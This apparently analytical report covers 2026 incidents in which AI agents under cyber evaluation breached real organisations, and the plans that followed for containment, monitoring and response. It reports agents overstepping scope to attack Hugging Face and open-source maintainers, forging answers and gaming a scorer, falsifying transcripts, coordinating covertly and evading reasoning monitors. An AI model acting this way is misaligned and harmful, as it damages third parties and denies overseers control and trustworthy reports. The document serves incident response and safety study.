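A model that can attack a network when told to may never do so otherwise. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether OpenAI's models would attack without being told to. They gave the models difficult hacking exercises in 100 scenarios. In each, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet.

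Everything outside the model was simulated. Another AI model wrote the response to each command, so the agents could not reach a real network or person. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2 percent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never tried this, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still on an earlier stage, so Souly and colleagues regard the rates as lower bounds for these scenarios.

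Planners should not use these figures in a risk model as the rate for ordinary training. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out this behavior, after similar incidents in which agents had acted on real systems. The 29.2 percent figure is closer to the conditional probability that Astra attacks an outsider, given that it is stuck on a hacking task and seems to have a way out. Planners still have to estimate how often agents get into that position and how often the classifiers would stop them. Axios reported that OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is encouraging for released products but of little help in an evaluation that requires those safeguards to be off.

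In the ten scenarios that had most often produced the behavior, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, which put anything not listed out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Developers should add such a sentence, but attacks remained far too common for it to count as a barrier.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgment, and it treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. Sometimes it did so after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This reply is standard in unattended tests, and a developer could change it to a refusal whenever an agent asks to go beyond its task. Finding out whether Astra would obey the refusal would require another test.

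OpenAI's own results ranked the two models in the opposite order. When it tested whether models stay within an authorized target, Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The results may both be right, because the tests used different situations. The fact that a model never went beyond its target in one situation is therefore a poor reason to relax its containment in the other.

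### Why test scores make weak upper bounds

Planners learn much more when a model succeeds at a step than when it fails, because success shows that the step is possible, at least under the test's conditions.

A test can be too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A planner can't use this number to judge whether an agent could sustain an attack that would take a person a month, because the true horizon could be 20 hours or 200.

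Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more. In a later post, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Better software around the model can also raise scores. A training facility has more computing power than almost any outside tester, so its agents may exceed the tester's score even if that score was accurate when recorded.

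Models can also recognize a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified attacking by pointing out that its surroundings looked simulated, so it might have behaved better if it had believed they were real. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks, but they still see reason for concern because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence of simulation was wrong. It once called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

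Making the simulation more realistic is only a partial remedy. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. Connecting the test to real systems would solve the problem but endanger outsiders. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that even after its own incident in July, AISI was unsure to what extent the agents had believed they were in a fictional test.

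Successes need checking too, because a model may reach the goal without using the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating is still a concern for containment, because an agent that finds an unintended route to a high score may also find a way out of a sandbox.

### No sign of danger is different from a sign of safety

How far a failed attempt should reassure anyone depends on whether the test would have revealed the ability if it existed. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model can complete a dangerous step. If the test catches that ability nine times in ten, and the model fails, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If the test catches it only three times in ten, the chance falls to about 15 percent, and the planner has learned very little. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that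 a model without the ability always fails.)

Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April, but the result was less informative because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never properly faced the industrial part. AISI said at the time that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A plan that treated the failure as a limit on what models could do would have been out of date within about a month.

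Finding no failures in tests of behavior also does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI added this caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after releasing Astra. To get closer to evidence of safety, testers have to show that their method can find a failure when one exists, for example by running it on a model known to have the ability being tested for.

Safeguard tests can meet this standard more easily if the testers have the model try to defeat the safeguard. OpenAI instructed Astra-class models to evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the models could do so under adversarial conditions, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Planners should therefore not rely on such a monitor alone to catch an agent that is trying to hide, although the finding does not show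 that the models evade monitoring in normal work.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a stand-down drill, in which an organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. The article recommends that organizations withhold system access until they are sure their agents will obey, and that they test agents working as a team.

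The drill has to check that agents lose their access as well as whether they obey the order to stop. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model's acknowledgment of the order proves little if the harness still accepts its commands. At a training facility, staff could start a large group of agents on harmless work, order them to stop, and use instruments the agents cannot access to confirm that their passwords no longer work, their programs have ended and their network traffic has stopped. The time between the order and the last recorded action would show whether the 15-minute limit for confirming a stop is realistic.

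Testing one agent at a time can miss failures that appear only when many run together. METR's investigation of the July attack found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages and files. In such a group, an agent that has received a stop command could pass unfinished work to one that has not. Small drills can also miss rare failures. If the command has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for each agent, a drill with 50 agents has a 95 percent chance of missing the problem. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one keeps running is about 70 percent.

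Passing the drill would show that the command reached every agent in it and that the facility could cut off their access at that scale, with those tools. One pass is weak evidence of reliability, and even ten passes in a row are compatible with a stop mechanism that fails one time in four. A pass also would not show that the command would work after agents had gained control of the system that sends it, or that it would reach a copy running elsewhere.

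Such a drill would also be weak evidence that the agents are willing to stop. Models have resisted shutdown in some laboratory experiments, and a model that recognized the drill might comply only because it was a drill. The most useful version would therefore not depend on the agents' cooperation. Staff could disable the usual stop channel, set some of the agents' harnesses to ignore the order to stop, and check whether the facility can still revoke access and end every program. If it can't, engineers can repair the fault before the next run.

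## How the 2026 incidents were detected, contained and closed

The ability to stop agents within minutes is of little use if nobody notices that they need stopping. After the July break-in at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents involved were its own. Anthropic and AISI then found cases in their own tests.

### A timeline of the Hugging Face attack

The dates in the table come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

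| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | – |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 32 days |
| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to a compromised internal service, which they take offline | 8 days |
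| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | 2 days |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | About a day at most |
| July 11 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server | 3 days |
| July 13 | The compromise of Hugging Face ends | 2 days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 3 days |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI; staff begin stopping the evaluation | 3 days |
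| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and informs Hugging Face | 1 day |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 1 day |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model chiefly responsible | 4 days |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back | 34 days |

### The warnings before the attack

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the internal service that supplied their software packages. In the first note, an agent asked for a file missing from its task. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity at about the time agents first got onto the internet, but the evaluations continued.

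Agents scanning the research network triggered the June 27 alert. On-call staff traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation behind the later attack. They also found that the agents were using the package service to pass messages and move through the network. Knowing this, they advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of the service brought it down. Responders found that an intruder had administrator access, took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after the alert. The next day, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents got out again through a different flaw in the same software.

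Restarting the evaluation on July 7 looks like the worst decision in the sequence. Responders had treated the event as a server break-in, so they repaired the server. On-call staff had connected the message board to the evaluation eight days before the restart, but the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why it mattered that agents were cooperating. A rule requiring responders to ask why the agents had attacked the service, as well as how, before restarting would probably have kept the evaluation switched off.

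### How the attack grew, and who noticed

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments. About 1,200 agents found a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, so a responder who dealt with only the first agent would soon have had dozens more to deal with.

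Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to forge correct answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

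At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face caught them with a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company did not know at the time whose agents they were. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

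OpenAI did nothing to stop the attack while it was going on. Activity dropped partly because many agents' runs ended early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many ended together. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosed attack, but as a customer worried about its own data.

An alert about a separate attack finally led OpenAI to discover its connection to the Hugging Face break-in. On July 19, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and staff investigating the attack found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it had seen the same outside account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. Without the July 19 attack, OpenAI might have taken considerably longer to make the connection.

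OpenAI's three alerts all came on weekends: Saturday, June 27; Sunday, July 5; and Sunday, July 19, the last at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco. Most of the break-in at Hugging Face also happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a severe alert pages someone within minutes on any day. Staffing may not have contributed to OpenAI's delays, but agents work as fast on a Sunday morning as at any other time, so a plan has to name someone who can stop a run then.

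### Stopping the evaluation and the model

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account and took over part of the evaluation's infrastructure. If staff had applied OpenAI's later 30-minute rule to this alert, they would have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

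Over the next day, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound connections from the research sandboxes, and later removed the package service from them.

Shutting down the model took longer. By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped every workload using the research model's family and secured the weights. On July 29 they found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. A developer needs a current list of every copy of a model and every job that uses it, because staff can only shut down the copies they know about.

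### What had to be true before training resumed

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. During the pause it strengthened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring, and tightened its alignment training and the thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves. It then allowed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

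OpenAI had a second reason for caution on August 7, when it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the company's critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had told the White House about the delay. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack.

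OpenAI kept the larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold until it had set higher safety and security standards for their training environment. It restarted the main run on August 28, 39 days after tracing the attack, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the new standards only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell what test the run had to pass or what result would have kept it stopped.

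A stopped workload must now meet conditions on the network, prompts, monitoring and review before it can resume. This is an improvement on July 7, when repairing a server was apparently enough. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a workload can resume. Its internal safety bodies reviewed the remediation plans, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover those plans. OpenAI restarted the large run, then paused training again after another incident 23 days later, on September 20.

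Legal consequences were also still unresolved in late August. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### The cases that other testers found

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts. It found signs of unauthorized internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. A misconfigured test environment had left the models connected to the internet. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

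The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months. Staff found it within two days of starting to look. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion.

AISI carried out its 122 test runs on July 25–28, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, and agents took 19 unauthorized actions. Scientific American reports that the agents pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, sent malicious files to real people, and left behind accounts that later agents could use.

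| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: three breaches | AISI: 122 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Agents could reach a shared internal service and get out through it | Tests that should have been isolated had internet access | Internet access was on by design, but nothing confined agents to their targets |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced the agents | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | AISI |
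| Time to detection | 9 days from the first command on a Hugging Face server until OpenAI traced it | About three months for the earliest breach | Discovered after agents had begun acting on the live internet |
| Notification | Hugging Face the same day, the public a day later | Affected organizations after 3 days, the public after 6 | Public report within about 8 days of the last run |
| First action | Stopped the evaluation, then blocked it | Stopped all cyber evaluations | Contained the incident within about an hour of discovery |

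Anthropic's response extended beyond its tests to include a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organizational changes, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. The Meta and Google cases arose at Irregular, the contractor that had also worked on Anthropic's evaluations. In another 2026 case, agents gained access to a Medicare portal.

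### Where the responses broke down

Developers relied too much on other people to find their failures. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, and Anthropic looked for its own failures only because OpenAI had gone public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. Relying on victims to detect attacks is especially risky because most organizations an agent might reach have nothing comparable to the monitoring at Hugging Face, a technology company.

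Contractors make it harder to know who is supposed to be watching. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment provided by Irregular, so a setup mistake could go unnoticed if each company assumed the other had checked. A contractor that serves several developers can also repeat the same mistake for all of them, a common-cause failure across the industry. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is the right assumption for an emergency plan, because the developer chose to run the model there and usually knows best what the model can do.

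Notification was slow compared with the 15-minute limit for nuclear plants. Anthropic identified its breaches on a Friday and told the affected organizations the following Monday. It may have needed time to work out whose systems they were, and it had reached only two of the three organizations when it published its account. Still, an organization that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to change its passwords, so any stolen credentials could have been used for three more days.

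OpenAI informed Hugging Face quickly, on the day it made the connection. The longer delay came before that, and a plan that sets a deadline only once a developer is sure of the cause would not have shortened it. After the June 27 alert, OpenAI knew that agents were moving through its network in ways they should not. A rule could require a developer at that stage to check whether any agent had contacted outside systems, and to warn the owners of those systems even if the details were unclear.

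Unclear authority was a problem at OpenAI throughout. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff decided in June that the evaluation could continue, and in July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance. None of these groups seems to have had both full information and a clear duty to stop the run. OpenAI has acknowledged that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and problems like this often end up with nobody responsible for them.

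Responders also left material in place that later agents could use. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. The accounts that agents left online in AISI's tests created a similar risk. Closing an incident therefore requires both ending the agents' runs and finding and removing the files, accounts and passwords they left, including those on other companies' systems.

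### What went well

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without help from the developer. Its staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally have taken days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers. An AI developer that depends on another company's model could face the same obstacle, and it would be better to discover this in a drill than during an incident.

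OpenAI and Hugging Face were able to connect their investigations because evidence had survived. OpenAI preserved the compromised service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5, and later kept the files that agents had placed on an outside account. Hugging Face could then compare the credentials in those files with its own records.

Anthropic and AISI both stopped quickly once they noticed a problem. AISI's one-hour figure is measured from discovery, so it is evidence that the institute could contain an incident, but not that it was monitoring closely. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations at the first signs of trouble, before it had confirmed any breach. In June, by contrast, OpenAI staff identified the activity but let the run continue.

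OpenAI's disclosure of the incident also helped, because it led Anthropic to find breaches that might otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but it set the period they could study and could redact their report. The volume of material also forced the investigators to rely heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They disclosed these limits and believed that, apart from exceptions they marked, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions.

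First reports of an incident tend to need correcting. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI later added to its report that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that dated corrections are useful because they preserve what each company knew at the time, and that changing the report silently would be the real failure. Companies that fear being caught in an error will wait until they are certain before they publish, which delays the warning to everyone else.

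### Warning shots or badly configured tests?

People disagree sharply about what these cases mean, even when they accept the same facts. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats the Hugging Face attack as evidence of misalignment and the cases together as a warning about models that are hard to contain. The center expects more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down, because it thinks making computer security strong enough for reliable containment would take years, while models improve much faster. An investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one.

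Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" stop people from telling autonomy apart from a faulty reward function. In her view, the system was working on a task that people had assigned it and given it the access to do. She added that few people understand the limits of sandboxes or of the tools that developers give these models. Common Dreams reported her comments the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

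Her reading fits the Anthropic and AISI cases fairly well. In both, the models had instructions to hack and a working internet connection. If a model believes that everything it can reach is part of the exercise, better configuration could have prevented that error. But configuration doesn't explain everything. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that Anthropic's three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that the targets were real. In AISI's tests, 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model, Mythos 5.

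The Hugging Face case is harder to describe as a system using the access it was given, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their task. This evidence, which came out a month after Khlaaf's comments, weakens the claim that the agents were only doing what they had been told, but it does not show that they wanted anything beyond a passing score.

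Other evidence suggests the agents were less sinister than the word "escape" implies. A Hugging Face engineer who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

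OpenAI's findings about training partly support both sides. The models increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their intended tools did not work, and the training software sometimes rewarded them when this succeeded. Khlaaf could fairly call this a faulty reward function. The Center for AI Safety could reply that a faulty reward is one of the main ways a model becomes misaligned, and that the resulting habit carried over from training into the evaluation. They would still disagree about whether such habits will become catastrophic in more capable models, and the 2026 cases cannot settle that.

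The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. If a company configured a test badly, the company is plainly responsible. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Schneier compares the attack with the 1988 Morris worm, a self-spreading program that escaped its author's control, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law used against that author. Talk of a rogue AI may make that question easier to avoid.

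### Plans that work on either reading

Staff should stop a run if agents start communicating through a channel that nobody gave them. Either the environment has a flaw that allows this or the agents are working against its limits, and staff should find out which after stopping the run.

Isolation needs testing before each run and again before any restart. One test is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox and check that it cannot reach the internet, including through shared services. This would probably have caught Anthropic's misconfiguration, but it would not have caught the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used on July 8. A restart after an incident therefore also calls for changing what the agents are allowed to do or how closely people watch them.

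Impossible tasks should have their own limit. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it allowed them more reasoning on a task. A developer could end a run after a set amount of effort without progress, or give the agent an accepted way to report that the task cannot be done. Some hard problems take a long time, so agents might abandon tasks they could have solved. But either measure would help whether the cause is a badly built test or a model that keeps trying for too long.

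Developers should also review old transcripts regularly, without waiting for a competitor to report a problem. Anthropic's two-day search shows how much a review can find, and a monthly one could have found the April breach by May. Reviewers need records that agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its own monitors use. That is reassuring for now, and a good reason to keep those logs on separate systems.

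### What these cases cannot show about frequency

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but neither rate is a good guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary training.

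The two samples measured different things. Anthropic reviewed a large archive of evaluations, while AISI reviewed a small set of runs that always had internet access. AISI's result also depends heavily on how often it happened to test Mythos 5. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". That caution still applies after several more disclosures, because developers choose what to look for and the cases share contractors, models and kinds of test.

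A developer with no reported incidents may have good containment, or it may never have searched its transcripts. Incidents are also hard to count, since the Hugging Face attack could be one incident, or 700 if each participating agent counts separately. To estimate an incident rate for a risk model, a planner would need each developer's total number of runs with tools, the share that someone reviewed, and a record of which safeguards were on.

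## Emergency plans proposed by government agencies and researchers

On October 16, 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices draw on NIST's guidance for ordinary computer incidents and on its AI center's experience testing frontier models securely. They cover what a developer should do at its own facility. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have asked what governments could do about an AI system running where its developer can't reach it.

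### When the AI system is the source

Most computer incidents begin when someone attacks a system, and responders try to remove the attacker and restore it to normal operation. NIST's guidance on this work dates back to 1991. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the guidance once helped organizations set up a response team. The latest edition, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), treats incident response as part of everyday risk management. Nelson notes that AI can be the target of such incidents, or either side can use it to deceive, for example in an attacker's phishing emails or a defender's decoy.

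In a control incident, the AI system causes the incident. The developer has already put it inside the network, and it has passwords and a task to complete. Responders therefore have to establish what the agent was trying to do as well as how it got through. OpenAI's responders had not done this before the restart on July 7.

Stopping one agent may leave many others running with the same weights and task. National Law Review reports that the agencies want responders to check whether similar agents took part in the incident and whether the same control has failed elsewhere.

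Incidents involving agents are also hard to reproduce because a model can behave differently under similar conditions, ExecutiveGov reports from NIST's workshop in May. This makes repeating a test a less reliable way to confirm a repair. If an agent escapes in one run out of 20, ten test runs have about a 60 percent chance of showing no escape even without a repair. A developer would need 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

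| Stage | Familiar from computer security | Added for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Grant only the access that the work needs, list equipment and risks, keep clean backups | Limit how agents communicate with each other, state the limits of the task, write a policy that software can enforce |
| Detect | Watch computers and networks | Watch the model's reasoning and output too, and expect output that could attack the monitor |
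| Respond | Save logs, cancel passwords, rebuild machines | Save weights and checkpoints, pause similar agents |
| Recover | Restore from clean copies and fix the flaws | Avoid training the model to repeat or hide the behavior |
| Report | Tell victims and the authorities | Report near misses, and explain what the agent did without permission and why |

NIST may divide its guidance in a similar way. According to MeriTalk, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Responders will still need both parts, because an agent that breaks into another company causes both kinds of incident.

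### Preparing, detecting and responding

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that the developer write a control policy before a run, specifying responses that software will carry out in defined situations. A set of site emergency levels would be one form of this policy. The agencies also recommend that operators discard machines after a single use and that agents communicate with each other only through intended channels. Either measure would probably have hindered the agents that used a shared service as a message board.

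The agencies also ask developers to tell agents clearly what their task includes and what is off limits. AISI's tests of Astra suggest that such instructions help but cannot replace containment.

People and AI systems should both try to defeat the controls before the developer relies on them. The agencies would use AI attackers only where their out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, because an AI tester might itself stray from its task. They leave the testing of critical systems to future work. This is an awkward gap, because a capable AI agent is probably the most realistic test of a control meant to stop one.

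A cheaper measure is a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to the developer. It would help when the victim knows whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face did not know this in July, so developers would also need a shared contact point that could pass a warning to all of them.

Emergency plans also need to specify what responders can switch off. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends a decision tree that shows what an organization can isolate without breaking its operations, and the consequences of doing nothing. In his experience, the teams that respond well are those that "did the governance work when it was boring", not those that are faster. This is a practitioner's judgment, and he gives no figures to support it. The decision tree would still be useful at a training facility, where staff on duty overnight may not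 know whether closing one gateway will stop a single test or every job on the site.

The agencies ask developers to define what each agent is permitted to do and to watch for activity outside those limits at several levels, from the model to the network. Agents must not be able to interfere with the monitors. Some monitors are language models that read what agents write, so an agent's output could contain instructions meant to mislead them. The agencies therefore ask developers to treat that output as a possible attack.

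In the TechRadar article, a Mitiga executive objects that the list of levels leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other companies' systems. He recommends relying on logs created by the receiving system, because agents do not write them, and treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. His company sells security services, but the events of July support him, since Hugging Face's own records of stolen credentials helped connect the attack to OpenAI.

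Once staff or software detect an incident, the affected runs should stop automatically and similar agents should pause. Responders should then cancel any credentials the agents used, rebuild the damaged systems and remove hidden routes back in. National Law Review adds that investigators should keep a record of rejected actions. A blocked attempt may reveal an agent's aim better than a successful one, since an action can succeed by accident.

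Preserving evidence is risky because the weights and checkpoints that investigators need are also the files that a thief or another agent would want. A developer should move them to isolated storage and list them with its other copies. Saved logs may contain personal data that the company is supposed to delete, and National Law Review advises lawyers to settle such conflicts before an incident.

The agencies also want people to verify the key facts and want models from a different family to cross-check them, because a model closely related to the one under investigation may share its blind spots.

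### Recovery that does not teach the model to hide

Restoring an ordinary server to a clean copy usually removes what the attacker changed, but an incident during training may also change the model. If an agent leaves its sandbox, finds the answer to its task and gets a high score, reinforcement learning makes the same behavior more likely in the next version, and repairing the sandbox does not reverse this.

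National Law Review describes the agencies' remedy, "training-safe recovery". Recovery from an incident during training must not reinforce the behavior that led to it or make later misbehavior harder to detect. Developers could meet the first condition by returning to a checkpoint from before the incident and excluding the affected attempts from further training. They would lose some work, and they could not be sure that the behavior hadn't started before the incident they noticed. At OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings before anyone recognized the problem.

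It is harder to avoid teaching concealment. An obvious response to an escape is to penalize the model whenever a monitor catches a similar attempt. But the penalty reaches only the attempts that the monitor catches. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, of which 90 are open and 10 are hidden from the monitor. If training removes 85 of the open attempts and none of the hidden ones, the total falls to 15. That looks like a great improvement, but the monitor used to catch nine attempts in ten and now catches only one in three. (The numbers are invented.)

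OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for expressing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating without expressing the intention, and the monitor that read the reasoning missed the cheating. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training, so that the model is never rewarded or penalized based on what that monitor finds. Nobody has published a test of a full recovery procedure built on this principle.

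Before work restarts, the agencies ask for verified clean copies of the weights and of the software around the model, repairs or reports for any flaws the agent used, and working monitors and shutdown controls. Managers must also record the decision to restart and the risk they accept. The record would give someone a reason to ask what the restart assumes and would later show investigators who agreed to it, though it would not guarantee a good decision on a day like July 7.

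### Telling victims, governments and other developers

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which companies can easily confuse. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government body of a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. A company could comply with every reporting duty and still leave its competitors exposed to a flaw that its agents had just used.

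The agencies ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organizations that it only passed through, and to give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts. After making any legally required reports, developers can voluntarily tell NIST's and NSA's AI centers about control incidents and near misses. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want developers to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

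Reports of near misses are the most useful for preventing accidents and the easiest to neglect. Since 1976, pilots and others in US aviation have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have less reason to be open. National Law Review points out that the practices do not mention legal privilege, so a company that writes a frank account of a near miss may worry that it will be used against the company in court.

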